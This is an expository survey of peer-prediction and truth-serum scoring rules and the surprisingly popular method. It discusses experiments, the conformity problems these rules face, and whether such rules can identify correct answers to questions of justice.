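| Unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2%, all claiming M&M's | none |

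Under the first rule, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout and another third switched to claiming them. This paid off, with players earning an average of $1.13 per round. The last two rules were meant to prevent this. They discouraged unanimous claims, but only 20% of players under the third rule and 16% under the fourth were honest for the whole game.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. In this game, people were less honest under peer prediction than under flat pay. Part of the difference may be because the people on flat pay did not see anyone else's claims. Gao and colleagues add that telling the truth about a candy takes no more effort than lying, so people on flat pay could not save effort by lying. They also suggest testing groups that change every round, since fixed groups have more opportunity to coordinate.

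Other experiments have gone better. Shnayder and colleagues mention one in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem, perhaps because it was hard to settle on one of the many possible answers. In another, people counted the nouns in a list of 30 words, and a bonus for matching a random peer improved their accuracy more than a bonus for matching a known answer. Residents who answer one survey in private would find it harder to coordinate than players who meet for 20 rounds. Still, the candy game is good evidence that people can find a profitable uninformative equilibrium without talking to one another.

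### Subtracting agreement across questions

With a single question, the researcher cannot tell whether residents agree because they have thought about it or because they have all decided to say yes. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) shows that asking several questions makes it possible to tell. People who always say yes give matching answers even to different questions, so the researcher rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement across different questions.

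Suppose Ana and Ben honestly answer four questions:

| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Is a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth just? | yes | no |
| Do shorter hospital queues matter more than smaller classes? | yes | yes |
| Should voting be compulsory? | no | no |
| Is it fair to charge drivers for entering the city centre? | no | no |

Ana and Ben agree on three of the four questions, or 75%. Pairing each of Ana's answers with Ben's answers to the other three questions gives 12 mismatched pairs, and the answers match in five of them, or 42%. The score is 0.75 − 0.42 = 0.33. If they had both said yes to everything, they would have agreed on all four questions and in all 12 mismatched pairs, for a score of 1 − 1 = 0. If they had each answered by tossing coins, they would also have scored zero on average, since they would have agreed about half the time in both comparisons.

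Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest answers form an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives raters a higher score. Their proof covers questions with a right answer, even if the researcher doesn't know it, such as whether an image is offensive under a site's rules. They assume that a rater who looks carefully is right more often than not. Shnayder and colleagues drop the assumption that a right answer exists and require only that people's opinions on the same question are correlated. Researchers can therefore apply the method to value judgments, but it then measures how well opinions predict each other.

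Both versions also assume that nobody can tell in advance which questions will attract more yeses. That may be true of a batch of similar images, but probably not of the four questions in the table. If respondents know which answer is popular on each question, they can agree by giving that answer. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) raises this danger for peer prediction in general.

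Questions with more than two possible answers require a further change to the rule. If Ana calls the tax "very unjust" and Ben calls it "unjust", the simple rule treats them as disagreeing, although each answer makes the other more likely. Shnayder and colleagues found this pattern in the grades students gave each other on a large online course platform, so the original guarantee did not cover those grades. Their Correlated Agreement method counts two answers as a match if people give them together more often than chance would predict. The researcher has to know which pairs these are or learn them from a large number of questions.

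Under this method, no strategy scores higher than honesty, and answering without forming an opinion scores strictly lower. However, the method may not preserve some distinctions between answers. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates that honesty is strictly best only if no two answers have the same list of matches. If "unjust" and "very unjust" match exactly the same answers, a respondent can replace one with the other without lowering their score.

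### Paying for information

Ana's score of −0.68 on the hospital question also reflects how much her answer reveals about Ben's. Without her answer, the researcher would have given Ben a 50% chance of saying yes, which scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. Her honest answer improves the forecast to 58%, for an average score of −0.680. The improvement of about 0.013 is the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If everyone always says yes, Ben's answer is already certain without Ana's, so the mutual information is zero.

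Kong and Schoenebeck built a general framework on this idea, in which the researcher pays respondents according to the mutual information between their answers. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026), a measure of this information works only if it is zero when two people's answers are unrelated and does not rise when either person garbles an answer. Garbling means replacing an honest answer with one produced from it by a fixed rule or by chance, such as always saying yes or lying one time in four.

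The second requirement is called the data-processing inequality. Ana's report carries information about Ben's opinion only because her own opinion does. If she misreports a quarter of the time, her report becomes a less reliable guide to her opinion, and therefore to his. The chance that Ben says yes when she says yes falls from 58% to 54%, and the mutual information falls from 0.013 to 0.003. No way of scrambling her opinion could raise it above 0.013. But the inequality doesn't cover answers based on something other than her opinion, such as a party line that Ben also follows.

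The researcher doesn't know the true mutual information and has to estimate it from the answers. To preserve the incentives, the estimate has to be right on average, and for the standard measure of mutual information no finite number of questions makes this possible. Kong found another measure that avoids the problem. For yes–no questions, it is based on the following quantity, the determinant of the table of joint answers:

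(share both yes × share both no) − (share only Ana yes × share only Ben yes)

In the hospital example, this is 0.29 × 0.29 − 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.04. If both always say yes, it is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0.

Aznag and colleagues worked out how many shared questions such measures require. With three or fewer, the only measure that can be estimated correctly on average is one that always equals zero. With four or five yes-no questions, only Kong's measure and rescaled versions of it work. With six, others work too. If the number of questions can vary at random, a measure based on the quadratic scoring rule needs fewer than three on average.

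These average payments are small, and any one person's score may be mostly luck. In the hospital example, honest residents agree with each other 58% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin agrees 50%. It would take about 150 similar questions for that difference to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A short survey can therefore be enough to encourage honesty, but identifying the more informative respondents requires a long one.

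### Paying more for rarer answers

The peer truth serum rewards a respondent only for matching a peer, and it pays more for a match on a rare answer than on a common one. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) describes the original version and an improved one. In the original, the payment for a match is 1 divided by the answer's expected frequency, so a match on an answer that 10% of people usually give is worth 10, and a match on one that 50% usually give is worth 2. This can make it worthwhile to report a minority opinion, but it also gives people a reason to collude on the rarest answer.

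Radanovic and colleagues remove that temptation by calculating the frequencies from people's answers to many similar questions, so a rare answer stops being rare if everyone gives it. They also subtract 1 from every payment. A person whose answer doesn't match therefore loses 1, and if everyone gives the same answer to every question, each person earns 1 − 1 = 0.

In one example, 40 workers answer ten questions by choosing *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*. Half of all the answers are *a* and a tenth are *c*, so matching a peer earns 1 on *a* and 9 on *c*. A mismatch loses 1. A worker who picks *c* without reading the question matches one time in ten and averages 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Picking *a* without reading also averages 0. Now suppose she reads the question and decides on *c*, and that 30% of her peers on that question say *c* while 50% say *a*. She can expect 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2 for *c* and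 still 0 for *a*. Her answer scores higher even though fewer peers chose it, because *c* is more common on this question than it is overall.

Like the Bayesian truth serum, this method rewards answers that are more common than expected, but it estimates the expected frequencies from answers to other questions, so respondents don't have to predict what others will say. The questions must be comparable. Forming an opinion must also raise a respondent's estimate of the chance that a peer shares it by a larger factor than it raises their estimate for any other answer.

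### A simpler design for rankings

There is not much evidence that these repairs make real people more honest. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, including the Bayesian truth serum, and found the evidence sparse and generally weak. He puts much of the blame on complexity. Researchers struggle to explain most of the methods to participants, which makes them hard to test and hard to use. (This may matter less for software, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models.)

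One of the more promising results that Lehmann describes comes from an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to different payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks. One group earned more the closer their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. This group was more accurate than people whose pay did not depend on their answers, and not significantly less accurate than people scored against the real outcomes. But participants had good reason to think that the panel would be close to the truth, and it is unclear which panel could play that role for questions of justice.

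*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple method for scoring rankings. Suppose Ana ranks four public services in the order hospitals, schools, roads, parks, and Ben ranks them hospitals, roads, schools, parks. Four services make six pairs, and Ana and Ben order five of them the same way. Ana's score is based on the number of agreements minus disagreements, here 5 − 1 = 4 out of a possible 6. Statisticians call this measure Kendall's tau.

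This method pays people for agreeing, which usually encourages them to hide minority opinions. Chen and colleagues show that it rewards honesty under two main conditions. First, no item can be a favourite before anyone forms an opinion. Second, whenever someone prefers one item to another, a peer must be more likely than not to share that preference, whatever else the person knows. Under these conditions, an honest ranking improves a respondent's chances of receiving at least any given amount, so even people who dislike risk should be honest.

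The conditions are plausible when a teacher asks students to rank anonymous essays, but much less plausible when residents rank public services. A resident who would put parks above hospitals probably knows that most people disagree, and this method would reward her for ranking hospitals above parks instead. Chen and colleagues also have to assume that people cannot coordinate on an outside ordering of the items, because if everyone ranked the services alphabetically, for example, they would agree perfectly.

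### Swapping yes and no

None of the repairs for yes–no questions deals with the possibility that all residents agree to say yes when they mean no, and no when they mean yes. In the table of four questions, every answer changes, but Ana and Ben still agree on three questions out of four and in five mismatched pairs out of 12, so their score is still 0.33. The determinant in the hospital example is still 0.04, because the two groups who agree have swapped places. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, note that even in the designs that make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, at least one other equilibrium pays as much.

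People are unlikely to organise such a swap, and if Ana tried it alone, her score would fall from 0.33 to −0.33. The tie matters more for interpreting the scores, which depend only on which answers match. If the residents of one suburb judged every question of justice correctly and the residents of another got every one wrong, with the same pattern of agreement, both suburbs would earn the same scores.

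A researcher needs outside information to tell the two suburbs apart, but a small amount can be enough. Liu and Chen need to know only whether the true answer is more often yes or no across the whole set of questions. With enough questions and respondents, they can then estimate how often people err and correct the scores accordingly. On seven sets of human judgments with known answers, their scores ranked respondents much as scores based on those answers did. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that it would also help to have even a small chance that a trusted person answers each question honestly and is right more often than not.

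A researcher can get this information for a batch of images by checking a few by hand. But the claim that most of the policies on a list are just is itself a value judgment. To choose the trusted person, the researcher would already have to know who judges questions of justice well, which is Williams's circle again.

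## Can a scoring rule find the minority that knows better?

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum give people reasons to answer honestly, but an honest answer can still be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that aims to find the correct answer. It picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than respondents predicted. Prelec and his colleagues argue that this answer is likely to be true even if most people reject it.

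### Philadelphia and Harrisburg

A researcher asks a group of people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what percentage of the group will say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but most say yes, probably because they remember Philadelphia as a large and historic city. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered because they know the mistake is easy to make. Both groups therefore predict a large share of yeses, and the actual share is lower than the average prediction. This makes "no" more popular than predicted, or "surprisingly popular", so the rule selects it over the majority answer.

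The rule can also side with the majority. Most people correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and the share who answered yes was higher than respondents had predicted.

It might seem simpler to give confident people more weight. But when Prelec and colleagues put the Philadelphia question to 33 people at MIT, the two sides were about equally confident. They also prove that votes and confidence cannot always identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. In their idealised version of the two questions, only the predictions differ:

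| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |

### When the rule picks the right answer

The proof for yes–no questions compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. Respondents know both figures but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% say yes, fewer than the average prediction. If it were the capital, 90% would say yes, more than the average prediction. The surprisingly popular answer is correct in both worlds, although the majority says yes in both.

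The rule works only if an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Prelec and colleagues derive this condition from assumptions like those behind the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents must also know how people would vote if each answer were true, and vote for an answer only if their evidence makes it probable enough. Under these assumptions, the rule finds the answer that best fits the group's evidence, but that answer can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

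Some departures from the assumptions do little harm. The result stays the same if people predict the vote only for the world they think more likely. Respondents who find the prediction too hard and write 50% pull the result towards the majority's answer.

Dishonest predictions are a bigger problem. Suppose 20% of a town's residents favour a policy, and its opponents predict 22% support. If the supporters honestly predict 25%, the average prediction is 22.6%, which is above the actual 20%, so their view is not surprisingly popular. If they all predict 0%, the average falls to 17.6% and their view becomes surprisingly popular. For controversial topics, Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to the Bayesian truth serum. That would not deter supporters who care more about the result than the payment.

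### Tests on capitals, skin lesions and art

Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 items in seven surveys. In three of them, a total of 116 people at MIT and Princeton judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital. The rule made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote. In another survey, 39 online workers judged 80 general knowledge statements, and the rule made 14% fewer errors. Over all 490 items, it made 21% fewer.

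The other surveys tested professional judgment. Twenty-five dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. Biopsies had already established the correct answers. Art professionals and MIT graduate students estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. In both fields, the rule's answers matched the truth more closely than the majority's did, after correcting for chance agreement.

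The art results show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had already allowed for expensive works being rare, so the vote counted that consideration repeatedly. The rule corrected for this by reducing the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

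The size of these gains depends on the choice of questions. The largest city is the capital in only 17 states, so the surveys about capitals had many questions that could easily mislead people. For the general knowledge survey, the researchers chose questions on which the majority would be wrong about half the time. When the majority is usually right, the rule has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a right answer.

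Prelec and colleagues suggest that the rule could also help panels judge artistic merit, or settle questions of policy and law whose answers nobody can verify. They did not test this, although their art survey asked people to give each work a thumbs up or a thumbs down and to predict how others would respond. The article makes no use of those answers, and there is no record of whether a painting deserved a thumbs up that could be used to check them, as a sale price can be used to check estimates of its value.

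### Tests on games and elections

Later results have been mixed. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the rule to rankings and found that even a little information about people's predictions helped it outperform standard voting methods. (With language models in place of people, it did worse than a majority vote, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025).)

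Forecasting has proved harder. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) applied the rule to a season of 256 American football games, using the forecasts of people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. They first reported 174 correct picks, but a corrigendum that fixed a coding error lowered the figure to 170. That was better than 69 of the 94 media experts they tracked, but they concluded that it was slightly worse than a majority vote of the same participants. In one game, 22% of participants expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers. Participants had predicted, on average, that only 20% would, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost.

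Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests, with these percentages of correct forecasts:

| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
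| 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections | All online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections | High scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | A group that knew the sport well | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, and small studies can easily miss a real advantage. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, 30 ideal respondents answered 50 questions, and the rule beat majority voting by a significant margin only about 40% of the time. Still, the pattern in the table makes sense, because the rule can only bring out knowledge that someone in the group has, and most students have no special knowledge of who will win on Sunday.

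In the football and election tests, the rule did best after the researchers used quizzes with answer keys to pick out the knowledgeable people. When people identified themselves as experts on politics instead, the rule did worse than with the whole group. This makes the rule hard to use on value questions, because a quiz on tax law could identify people who know the facts about a wealth tax, but no agreed quiz could identify the people who judge best whether the tax is just.

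### Identifying experts from their predictions

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses people's predictions about others to set each person's weight. Participants give the probability that a statement is true, then the average probability they expect others to give. Each person's weight is proportional to the difference between the two numbers.

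Suppose Carla gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, Ben gives it 55%, and both expect the average forecast to be 50%. Carla's forecast differs from that expected average by 40 points and Ben's by 5, so hers counts eight times as much. The combined forecast is 86%, compared with a simple average of 72.5%. The reasoning is that everyone starts from the same prior and that people with strong private evidence move further from it. They know that most others lack that evidence, so they expect others' forecasts to differ from their own.

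The researchers tested the method on 459 people and 500 true-or-false statements from school science. Before comparing methods, they applied a standard adjustment that moves combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Their method then scored about six points higher than a simple average on a 100-point accuracy scale, and about nine points higher on the hardest questions. On a set of college basketball forecasts, it did not differ significantly from the other methods. Martinie and colleagues suggest that the basketball forecasters included no experts for the method to find.

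The same three researchers write in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* that the surprisingly popular rule does not always give better-informed people more weight. They also developed a version that uses confidence, which outperformed the original on 500 problems and gave more influence to people who were right more often on similar problems. *Whose data can we trust* applies a related idea to surveys, using people's predictions about one another to look for credible respondents.

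In all this work, a person stands out by disagreeing with what they take to be common opinion. That includes both people who have read the relevant chapter of a science textbook and people who believe a conspiracy theory. With science questions, researchers can check which group is larger.

### The thinking hierarchy

People who recognize a common mistake can usually predict that others will make it, but people who make the mistake are unlikely to predict that others will give the right answer. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this asymmetry to rank answers by how sophisticated the reasoning behind them is.

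One of their questions is how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. Of the 217 answers they analysed, 134 were "3", the ratio of the two circumferences, and only 16 were "4", the correct answer. The small circle turns four times because its centre travels around a path with four times the small circle's radius.

Each respondent gives an answer and names one or more answers that other people might give, without estimating percentages. The researchers count how often each answer occurs with each prediction. They then rank the answers so that respondents mostly predict answers ranked below their own, choosing the ranking that maximises the sum of the squared counts for such pairs. This ranking put "4" at the top.

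Kong and colleagues tested the method on 152 questions about mathematics, the board game Go, general knowledge and the pronunciation of Chinese characters. The top-ranked answer was correct on 134 of them, while the most popular answer was correct on 116, so the method halved the errors. On one question, it picked the correct answer even though only three people had given it, while 74 people had given the most popular answer.

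Their model assumes that shallow reasoners cannot reproduce deeper reasoning, but deep reasoners need not anticipate every mistake. In a well-known puzzle about the colour of a taxi, people who gave the correct probability of 41% predicted that others would give the usual wrong answer of 80%. They failed to predict the odder answers of 12% and 20%, though people who answered 80% did predict them.

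Kong and colleagues think the method could also help people understand public opinion about a policy. They tried it on one question without a definite answer, asking a class at Peking University why bar chairs are high. The most popular answer was that the bar is high, while the method's top-ranked answer was that high chairs allow better eye contact with people who are standing. The second answer may be cleverer, but the ranking is the only evidence that it is better.

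### A moral insight and the doctrine of a sect

Suppose a researcher surveys an eighteenth-century town in which 30% of people think it unjust to imprison someone for debt. Those people correctly predict that 30% will say so, and the other 70% predict that only 10% will. The average prediction is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%. Opposition to debtors' prisons is surprisingly popular because its actual share, 30%, is higher than the average prediction. Many people today would call that opposition a moral insight.

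In a second town, 30% of people belong to a sect that teaches that having one's portrait painted is a sin. Members see each other at worship every week and predict that 30% of the town shares their view. Outsiders rarely meet them and predict 10%. The average prediction is again 16%, so the rule selects the sect's doctrine just as it selected the insight.

In both towns, the rule detects a view whose support people underestimate. As with the Bayesian truth serum, a well-known poll would remove the effect without changing the arguments about debt or portraits. The moral insight could also lose because its supporters were too optimistic. If they expected 60% of the town to agree with them and everyone else predicted 20%, the average prediction would be 32%, and the rule would favour debtors' prisons.

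The rule worked on the Philadelphia question because the evidence depends on the truth. Atlases mark Harrisburg as the capital because it is the capital, so more people say "no" than would if Philadelphia were the capital. A child brought up in the sect would believe that portraits are sinful whether or not they are, so the number of believers is not evidence either way.

The case of debt is less clear. The proof applies only if the townspeople know how many of them would condemn debtors' prisons if those prisons were just. It is hard to say what would be different in that case, since the debts, the cells and the suffering would presumably all be the same. If careful reflection tends to lead people to moral truth, a correct view may attract more thoughtful people than an incorrect one. But the votes and predictions in the first town are not evidence for this, because they are identical to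 those in the second.

The thinking hierarchy has the same weakness. Members of the sect can easily predict that their neighbours see nothing wrong with portraits, but neighbours who have barely heard of the doctrine will not think to predict the sect's answer. The method would therefore rank the sect's answer above the neighbours' and treat the sect's members as the deeper thinkers.

### Understanding the other side

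However, the 30% knew how their neighbours would answer, while the neighbours were wrong about them by 20 points. If one side of a dispute understands the other's reasoning better than the reverse, it has probably considered more of the relevant arguments, which is some evidence of competence.

Research on factual questions gives good support for the idea that a scoring rule can find the minority that knows better. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) compares how well the two sides of a question predict the group's average estimate, and chooses the side that comes closer. On 50 statements about state capitals, this method was wrong twice, while a majority vote was wrong 24 times.

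The method is also easy to explain, which matters for certification. In an experiment with about 800 people, estimates improved more when participants learned which side had predicted others better than when they learned which side was larger or more confident. Estimates improved less when the researchers presented the same advice as the result of a coin toss, so people seem to have regarded accurate predictions as a sign of knowledge.

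But Zhang and colleagues prove that the method works only where people who are right also tend to predict others better. They could confirm that this condition held for state capitals because they knew the correct answers, but confirming it for questions of justice would require someone to know which answers were right.

Predicting how many people disagree with you is also much easier than understanding why they do. A pollster can do it without hearing any arguments. People with unusual views also have an advantage in making these predictions, because they hear the majority's opinion all the time and the majority seldom hears theirs. This would be true of the sect, the opponents of debtors' prisons and any other small group in a large town.

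A better test would have each side write out the other's case, then judge whether its own had been described fairly. A reformer who could explain why creditors wanted debtors' prisons, to the creditors' satisfaction, would show that she had not simply overlooked their reasons. That would be a reason to take her seriously, and failing would be a reason to doubt her judgment, but a skilled lawyer might pass on behalf of either side. If the creditors could explain her case equally well, the test would not favour either side, and they might still disagree about whether the prisons were just.

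## When do peer scores reward conformity?

The Bayesian truth serum does not reward siding with the majority as such, and the multi-task methods of Shnayder and colleagues and Radanovic and colleagues do not reward giving the same answer to every question. These defences work against the crudest kinds of conformity, but they can fail when respondents share something easier to report than their own judgment, or when one respondent understands a question better than everyone else.

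### Agreeing on the party line

Proofs that honesty earns the highest score usually assume that each person learns only one thing about each question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this is often untrue. A student who grades a classmate's essay can read it carefully, or can glance at its length and grammatical errors. These features take almost no effort to observe, are the same for every grader, and may have little to do with the essay's quality. Students who all grade on grammar may agree more closely than students who all weigh the argument.

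In politics, the party line is a cheap signal. Suppose one party dominates Ana's suburb and has published its position on 100 yes–no questions, with 50 of each answer. Residents who think for themselves agree with each other 58% of the time, as in the hospital example. Multi-task scoring would give these results:

| What residents do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Score |
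|---|---|---|---|
| Think for themselves | 58% | about 50% | about 0.08 |
| Repeat the party line | 100% | about 50% | about 0.50 |

Subtracting agreement across questions doesn't remove the reward for repeating the party line, because the line varies from question to question, as real opinions do. If everyone else repeats it and Ana gives her own opinions, she might agree with the line on 60% of the questions. She would score about 0.10, instead of the 0.50 she would get by repeating it.

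Competition between parties reduces the reward for conformity but does not make it fair. Suppose 60% of residents repeat one party's line and 40% repeat the line of a second party that takes the opposite position on everything. A follower of either party gains 0.5 when paired with an ally and loses 0.5 when paired with an opponent. Followers of the larger party therefore average 0.10, while followers of the smaller party average −0.10 and would score higher by repeating the larger party's line.

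A better formula cannot fully solve this problem. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown consider all methods that use only people's reports and don't require knowing in advance how their opinions are distributed. For any two signals that people could honestly report under such a method, one earns at least as high a score as the other, and the researcher may want the one that scores lower. The method cannot distinguish the two signals because it receives only the reports.

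The second theorem accounts for effort. Suppose people's careful opinions show exactly the same pattern of agreement as the low-effort signal. Both earn the same pay, but the careful opinions take work, so everyone is better off reporting the low-effort signal. The theorems prove only that every method of this kind fails in some situations. Whether one fails on a real survey would depend largely on how closely people's careful opinions agree and how well they know the party line.

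These results cover the robust truth serum for small groups but not Prelec's original, which needs a very large sample. The original gives some protection against conformity because residents whose scores add up to zero cannot raise their average by switching to the party line, though switching would still save them the effort of thinking.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) mentions a partial solution by Kong and Schoenebeck, which uses conditional mutual information. This measures how much Ana's answer helps predict Ben's once the party line is known. A simple version would score the 50 questions on which the party says yes separately from the 50 on which it says no. Within each batch, people who repeat the line agree just as much across different questions as on the same question, so they score zero. But the researcher has to know which signal people are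 copying. Respondents who couldn't score by repeating the party line might copy a newspaper's editorials instead.

People can also drift towards a common answer when a survey offers too few answers to capture differences in their opinions. One resident may find the wealth tax slightly unfair and another may find it outrageous, but in a yes-or-no survey each must decide how strong an objection counts as a "no". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that, under several payment schemes, people often settle on a different dividing line from the intended one, and sometimes on one that makes their answers uninformative. For example, if the researcher paid for simple agreement and most residents leaned towards yes, those with mild doubts would do better to say yes too. That would make "yes" even more common, giving people with slightly stronger doubts a reason to switch.

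### Why a few checks can work better alone

Universities can discourage shortcuts in peer grading by having teaching assistants grade some of the essays too. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways of doing this. Both give students a higher reward for matching the assistant's grade on checked essays. For unchecked essays, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other gives a flat reward.

One might expect peer prediction to reduce the number of checks needed, since it makes use of extra information. They prove that it never does under conditions that hold for every method of this kind they knew of, and it can increase the number. An example shows why:

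1. Reading an essay carefully costs a student effort worth 1 point. If an assistant checks the essay, a careful grade earns 4 points more than a quick one.
2. With flat pay for unchecked essays, careful reading is worthwhile if assistants check at least a quarter of them, because 0.25 × 4 = 1.
3. Now suppose peer prediction applies to the unchecked essays and the other students all grade on grammar. A careful grade loses 2 points there because it matches theirs less often.
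4. Careful reading is now worthwhile only if assistants check at least half of the essays, because 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Peer prediction gives each student a reason to do what the others are doing, even if they are all being lazy. Under a flat reward, a student only has to think about the chance of being checked. The same researchers had earlier introduced a flat-reward system, and they report that it worked well over three years in a large class.

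This remedy is not available for value questions, because no teaching assistant can supply a trusted grade for the justice of a tax. If a panel of philosophers supplied the grade, respondents would be paid for agreeing with the panel. A researcher might instead check the survey's factual questions, such as how much a similar tax raised elsewhere, and hope that people took equal care over the rest. However, checks deter shortcuts only if people cannot tell which answers might be checked. Most people can tell a question about revenue from a question about fairness, so they could look up the first and repeat the party line on the second.

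### The judge who sees further

People have a reason to think less than they could when they can report a signal that takes little effort to obtain. Peer scores can also penalize someone who has thought more than everyone else, because that person's answer may not match the others.

Let C stand for the considerations that everyone understands, E for a further consideration that only one judge has noticed, and T for her peers' answers. The peers cannot respond to something they haven't noticed, so assume that T depends only on C and on chance unrelated to E. Write I(X;T) for the mutual information between X and T. By the chain rule for mutual information:

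I(C,E;T) = I(C;T) + I(E;T | C)

The last term is what E reveals about the peers' answers to someone who already knows C. Since T does not depend on E once C is known, this term is zero:

I(C,E;T) = I(C;T)

The judge's extra insight, E, therefore gives her no information about her peers' answers beyond what C gives her. By the data-processing inequality, no report she bases on C and E can be more informative about those answers than C. Under a method that pays for this information, she can earn no more than someone who understood C perfectly and had never thought of E.

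If she has to give a single answer, her insight can even lower her score. Suppose a survey covers many proposed policies, and residents weigh the costs and benefits to people now alive. On this basis, half of the policies deserve a yes, and each resident gets the sums right 90% of the time. A judge called Dora also counts the effects on people not yet born. This reverses her verdict on one policy in five, from yes to no as often as from no to yes. Her multi-task score depends on which verdict she reports:

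- if she leaves out the unborn, she agrees with a peer 90% of the time and scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40
- if she reports her considered verdict, she agrees 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time and scores 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24

The mutual information between her answers and a peer's also falls, from 0.37 to 0.12. This is consistent with the proofs that honest answers score highest, because those proofs assume that a respondent has one opinion on each question and either reports it or garbles it. Dora knows two verdicts, one that counts the unborn and one that does not, and the survey accepts only one. If she could report both, the mutual information would return to 0.37, the same as for someone who had never thought about the unborn.

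The Bayesian truth serum doesn't reward her insight either, because E does not help her anticipate the distribution of opinion.

A low score would not show that Dora was wise. A neighbour who reversed one verdict in five because of a horoscope would also score 0.24, because her peers' answers reflect neither horoscopes nor concern for the unborn.

### Better peers and predicted mistakes

Adding peers who also see E would make the last term of the first equation nonzero, because their answers would depend on E. But in the yes–no survey, Dora's considered verdict scores 0.40 against a peer who shares her insight and 0.24 against one who does not, while the ordinary verdict scores the reverse. She therefore does better by being honest only if more than half of her peers already share the insight. A survey that let people report their reasons could reward her honesty before that point, although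 the reward would still depend on how many peers shared her insight.

A researcher could instead compare Dora only with people who think as carefully as she does, but identifying those people runs into Williams's circle again. Believers in the same horoscope would also earn 0.40 if the researcher compared them only with one another. Adding AI models as peers would help only if they did not share the public's blind spots.

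Another reply is to reward Dora for predicting other people's mistakes, by having her give her own verdict and then forecast what most residents would say. She should forecast well because she understands their reasoning. But by the same equation, someone who knew only C would forecast equally well, so accurate forecasts cannot show that her departures from common opinion are improvements.

She could also forecast what residents would say after hearing her argument about the unborn. Those answers could depend on E, so her insight might raise her score, but so might a talent for persuasion.

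### Kleros juries

Some organisations already settle disputes by rewarding agreement. Kleros is an online arbitration service that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. People who want to be jurors deposit the service's tokens, and a program selects a jury at random, though people who deposit more are more likely to be chosen. According to the project's white paper, jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and the tokens that the minority forfeits.

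Suppose a juror thinks a tenant is right but sees a 70% chance that the jury will side with the landlord. If voting with the winning side earns 10 tokens and voting with the losing side loses 10, she expects to gain 4 tokens by voting for the landlord and to lose 4 by voting for the tenant.

Appeals weaken this pull towards the first jury's opinion. Each appeal goes to a jury of twice the previous size plus one, so a jury of three is followed by one of seven and then one of 15. The final verdict determines who loses tokens at every stage. A juror who expects an appeal, and expects the larger jury to look more closely, therefore has a reason to look closely too.

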